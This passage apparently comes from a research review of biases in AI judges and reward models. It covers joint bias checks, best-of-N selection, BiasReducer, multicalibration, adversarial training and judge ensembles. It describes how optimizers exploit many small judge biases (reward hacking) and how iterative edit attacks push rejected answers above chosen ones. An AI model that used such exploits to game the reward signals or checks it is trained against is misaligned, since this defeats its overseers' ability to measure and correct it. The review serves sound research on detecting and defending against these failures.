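4. Report the average rise in the judge's score, in standard deviations of quality.

The first step can be rough because it only has to get the signs right. For the judge with 100 sensitivities of 0.05, we again assume that accidents of rewriting give the paired differences a standard deviation of 1. With only 50 pairs per feature, far too few to detect any single bias, about 64 of the 100 signs come out right, and the shift in the joint check is still (64 − 36) × 0.05 = 1.4. About 400 fresh pairs would be enough to detect it. Wrong signs always make the shift smaller, so it underestimates what an optimizer could gain.

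The second step needs fresh answers because reusing those from the first step would count chance errors in the estimated signs as bias. Adding up the absolute values of measured shifts has the same problem. These errors do not repeat on new answers, so an unbiased judge's average shift there is zero.

Rewriting can also raise the score by itself, since a judge may give higher scores to the rewriting model's style. In BiasReducer, their method for correcting reward models, Liu and colleagues isolated the effects of verbosity and emoji by subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite. In a joint check, the control could be a version in which a coin toss decides the direction of each change. This control involves as much rewriting, but its gains and losses mostly cancel if the effects are additive.

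The third step is probably the hardest. If people like the rewritten answers better, part of the rise is deserved, and the tester should subtract that part. A prompted judge is a poor substitute for people here because it may share the biases under test.

A joint check still misses features that nobody listed. It also misses features that matter only in combination, because their average sensitivity is zero and doesn't show which way to change them. If some features interfere with each other, the check can understate the danger, since an optimizer would drop those features. Repeating the check with random halves of the list would help. The check doesn't reduce the judge's accuracy, because it doesn't change the judge. But without published examples, we can't tell how well the result predicts what happens under optimization.

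### Testing the highest scores without a list

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measure a judge's total error without naming any features. They rank many answers to each prompt, all of known correctness, by the judge's score. If the top-ranked answers are correct less often than the average answer, selecting them does harm, whatever the cause. They use half of the data to check whether this happens and to set a limit on N, and the other half to test whether the limit helps. The split serves the same purpose as the fresh answers in a joint check.

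The test focuses on the highest-scoring answers because best-of-64 picks from the top 1% of scores about half the time, and an error there hardly changes an average over all answers. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few such failures, all in code generation. Their test predicted where limiting N would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

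The test can't show that a judge is reliable under heavier optimization than the pool allows. An error confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the pool approaches 1,000 answers, so a pool of 32 will rarely reveal it. The method also requires tasks with checkable answers, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots.

### BiasReducer

BiasReducer changes only the last step of a reward model, the weights w that turn the internal summary h into a score. Liu and colleagues first train a small network to read from h how much an answer has of each of their seven attributes. They then compute C, the covariance between h and that reading over ordinary answers. C points in the direction in which h tends to move when the attribute increases. The edit is

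w′ = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C

With λ = 1, the new weights have no component along C, so the score no longer correlates with the reading. For a linear head, this is the same operation Fein and colleagues use to remove single directions, except that they find the direction differently. A smaller λ removes part of the dependence, and a λ above 1 reverses it. For each attribute, the researchers pick the λ that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by at most 2 percentage points.

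For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores, without using preference labels. One version applies only the top-ranked correction, and the other applies up to four, with the 2-point limit applying to their total. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over five reward models.

| Corrections allowed | RM-Bench, hard cases | Arena pairs with style against preference | JudgeBiasBench |
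|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 17.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 7.1 |

Applying one correction yields between 74% and 88% of the gain from applying four. This could mean that each judge has one dominant bias, which would count against the argument that many small biases add up to a large one, but there are at least three other explanations.

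The benchmarks mostly test one bias at a time. JudgeBiasBench has a separate part for each bias, and corrections are selected separately for each part. In every Arena pair, people preferred the answer that was shorter and no more heavily formatted, so correcting for length alone helps a lot. Adding further corrections helps most on RM-Bench, where the worse answer can be both longer and more heavily formatted.

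The directions also overlap. C includes everything that tends to vary with an attribute in ordinary answers, so a single edit can reduce many small sensitivities at once. One sign of this is that a correction for sycophancy raised accuracy on the Arena pairs by 5.0 points, even though those pairs were selected for length and formatting.

The first correction can use up much of the permitted loss in accuracy. For one reward model on RM-Bench, λ was 0.875 for the first attribute, 0.5 for the next two and 0.25 for the fourth.

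The results therefore don't establish how many biases a judge has. They may also overstate the improvement, because in two of the three benchmarks the better answer always has the plainer style. A judge that had merely learned to penalize length and formatting would score well on both.

Liu and colleagues tested the corrected scores under optimization. In their reinforcement learning experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B against both the original and the edited reward model. With the edited model, Qwen3-4B's answers were 14% shorter and their rated quality was 0.24 points higher, while Llama-3.2-3B's answers were 8% shorter and about equally good. In best-of-256 selection, four corrections shortened answers more than one did, but the quality ratings were slightly lower. These tests measured only quality and a few listed attributes, so optimization may have shifted to exploiting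 a feature that nobody was tracking.

### Multicalibration

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people agree with it. When it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated overall but overconfident about longer answers and underconfident about shorter ones. Multicalibration requires calibration within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those where the first answer is longer.

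*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to prompted judges. Let f be the judge's probability that people prefer the first answer, and let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Within a group, the paper averages Y − f for each band of confidence and defines the judge's bias as the largest of these averages in absolute value. If f is 70% in some band but people prefer the first answer only 60% of the time, the bias is at least 0.10.

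The judge is multicalibrated if, for every group and band,

|average of (Y − f) · g| ≤ α · τ

Here g is 1 for comparisons in that group and band and 0 for all others, and the average runs over all comparisons. The number α is a tolerance. The noise scale τ is the square root of the average of f(1 − f), with comparisons outside the group counted as zero. If a share p of all comparisons falls in both the group and the band, the bias there is at most ατ/p.

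Suppose α is 0.01, f is close to 0.5, and half the group falls in the band. The bias is then at most about 2 percentage points for a group with 20% of all comparisons, but the limit rises to 10 points for a group with 1%, so the guarantee is much weaker for rare groups.

The method, CallM, leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its output. It takes f and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, then uses comparisons labelled by people to look for groups where f is systematically wrong. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The procedure finds the pattern in the inputs that best predicts the remaining error, subtracts a fraction of it from the prediction, and repeats this until the error on separate data falls below a tolerance.

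The bound also applies to groups that nobody has named, but with extra terms that disappear once the group is named. The most important extra term is the product of how much of the judge's error the numerical summary fails to capture and how much of the group membership it fails to capture. The product is small if either quantity is small, but if both are large, the bias can be extreme. For example, suppose a judge always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while people always prefer the first answer in half of the comparisons and never in the other half. If the summary contains no information about which half a comparison belongs to, the judge looks perfectly calibrated even though it is off by 50 points in both halves.

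On five datasets, CallM reduced the calibration error for answer position, length and model family by a median of 64%, 60% and 46%, respectively. Naming the groups cut the remaining error for length by about a third. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. A calibrated correction tends to improve accuracy because it changes a verdict only when the corrected probability crosses 50%. For example, it might replace a verdict that has a 40% chance of being right with one that has a 60% chance. But Ye and Li warn that too many rounds of correction can make predictions worse, so stopping early is important.

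The method treats people's preferences as the truth. If people favour longer answers for no good reason, the corrected judge will too.

Separate guarantees for 100 groups don't prevent small errors from adding up. Even if the judge meets the tolerance for each group, its error on a weighted combination of the groups can be as large as the weighted sum of the tolerances, and the proof for CallM relies on this sum. To limit the combined effect more tightly, the calibrator also has to check combinations, such as comparisons in which one answer has far more of the favoured features. CallM's search can find such a group if the numerical summary reflects it, so the method isn't limited to listed features.

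### Whether the guarantee survives optimization

Multicalibration limits average errors on comparisons like those in the calibration data, but an optimizer changes which answers occur. If it makes each answer r times as common, with a different r for each answer, the new average error is the average, over the original answers, of the error times r. The guarantee carries over only if the calibrator has also checked the groups after weighting them by r. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) states this condition as an assumption. Ye and Li also find that the guarantee transfers only as well as the checked functions can represent r.

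Selection by score is a favourable case because a score that is calibrated at every level for a prompt stays calibrated after selection. Best-of-N changes how common an answer is based only on its score, so answers with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. For the judge with 100 independent biases, answers with a score of s have an average quality of 0.8s, both before and after best-of-64 selection.

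Training can push these features much further. If it raises all 100 by one standard deviation without changing true quality, the score rises by 5 and the calibrated estimate of quality by 4. The total bonus is then ten standard deviations above its ordinary average. No realistic calibration set contains such answers, so the calibrator can't learn the correction. CallM's tests use fixed datasets and don't optimize answers against the corrected judge.

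Developers can instead limit the optimizer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes drawing from the top-scoring 1/M of the ordinary model's answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. No answer then becomes more than M times as common as before. With M = 20, an error that affects one in 10,000 ordinary answers affects at most one in 500 selected ones. This limits the total effect of all biases, listed or not, but it also loses any real improvement from stronger selection.

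### Training against adversarial edits

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models and two kinds of search model that rank passages to resist manipulation. To attack a reward model, they made up to 512 small edits to a rejected answer, one after another, keeping the edits that raised its score most. The attack succeeded if the rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one.

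The defence altered answers during training and penalized the model whenever an altered version scored higher than the original. It combined several kinds of alteration, including small changes to the numbers that represent the words, a technique derived from the fast gradient sign method. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, counting a failed attack as 512 edits.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
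|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to characters and words | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word replacements | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |

The attacks typically took dozens of edits, which is consistent with small gains adding up, but these averages don't show how much each edit contributed. The defence made the attacks harder but didn't stop them. Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

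Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against another. For example, training against token swaps did not reliably protect the three kinds of model against inserted sentences. The defence doesn't require a list of surface features, but it covers only the kinds of edit used in training, and none of these deliberately changed tone or formatting. Applying the same penalty to answers with all the favoured features raised at once would target their combined effect directly.

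Tamber and colleagues also used an 8-billion-parameter version for reinforcement learning. With a weak drift penalty, the language model trained against the hardened reward model won 46.5% of comparisons with one trained against the ordinary version and lost 42.5%. With a penalty twice as strong, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. It also tended to drift less from the starting model. The gains are modest, and the judge was a prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash, which may have surface preferences of its own. The hardened reward model used here fitted ordinary preference data slightly worse than the original, so its advantage under optimization probably didn't come from better accuracy on that data.

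### Combining several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge has 100 sensitivities of size 0.05, with signs that are random and independent across judges. An optimizer can gain 5.0 from one judge, but only about 1.0 from the average of 16, because the sensitivities mostly cancel.

Now suppose each sensitivity has a shared part of +0.03 and an individual part of +0.04 or −0.04. In a single judge, half the sensitivities are 0.07 and half are −0.01, so an optimizer can gain 4.0. Averaging 16 judges removes most of the individual part, but the optimizer can still gain 3.0 from the shared part, no matter how many judges are added. Judges trained on the same preference data probably resemble this second case.

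Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to mark answers to hard questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer supplied. The models were similarly accurate, but switching models could change leniency, the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer, by up to 56 percentage points. Averaging verdicts across models should reduce errors that differ between them. The study is less informative about errors the models share, because when at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed, their verdict became the correct label. An error that nearly all of them made would therefore count as correct.

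Letting AI judges debate their verdicts can make them less consistent. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, measured how often a verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them. When a 32-billion-parameter judge worked alone, 77% of its verdicts stayed the same after a swap and 74% after padding. After one round of debate with a second copy of the same model, the figures fell to 70% and 65%, and two more rounds hardly changed them. Some of the drop may be instability rather than bias, because the instructions encouraged the second model to disagree. The biases shrank when another model instead read several independent judgments and then wrote its own.

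*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from shared biases without any correct labels. It uses a few hidden factors to explain how the judges' scores vary together. Quality should raise all the judges' scores, while a preference for long answers may affect some judges more than others. The method assumes the strongest shared factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly. On 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

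CARE doesn't need a list of biases, but it assumes that quality is the strongest factor shared by the judges' scores. If every judge favours length to the same degree, length and quality leave the same pattern in the scores, and no method that uses only the scores can tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of answers rated by people to check which factor CARE treats as quality. Optimization makes the assumption less safe because the remaining answers can differ little in quality and much more in the features that the judges reward. The reported gains are for benchmark answers, which nobody had optimized against the combined score. For plain averaging, Gui and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimization in some settings.
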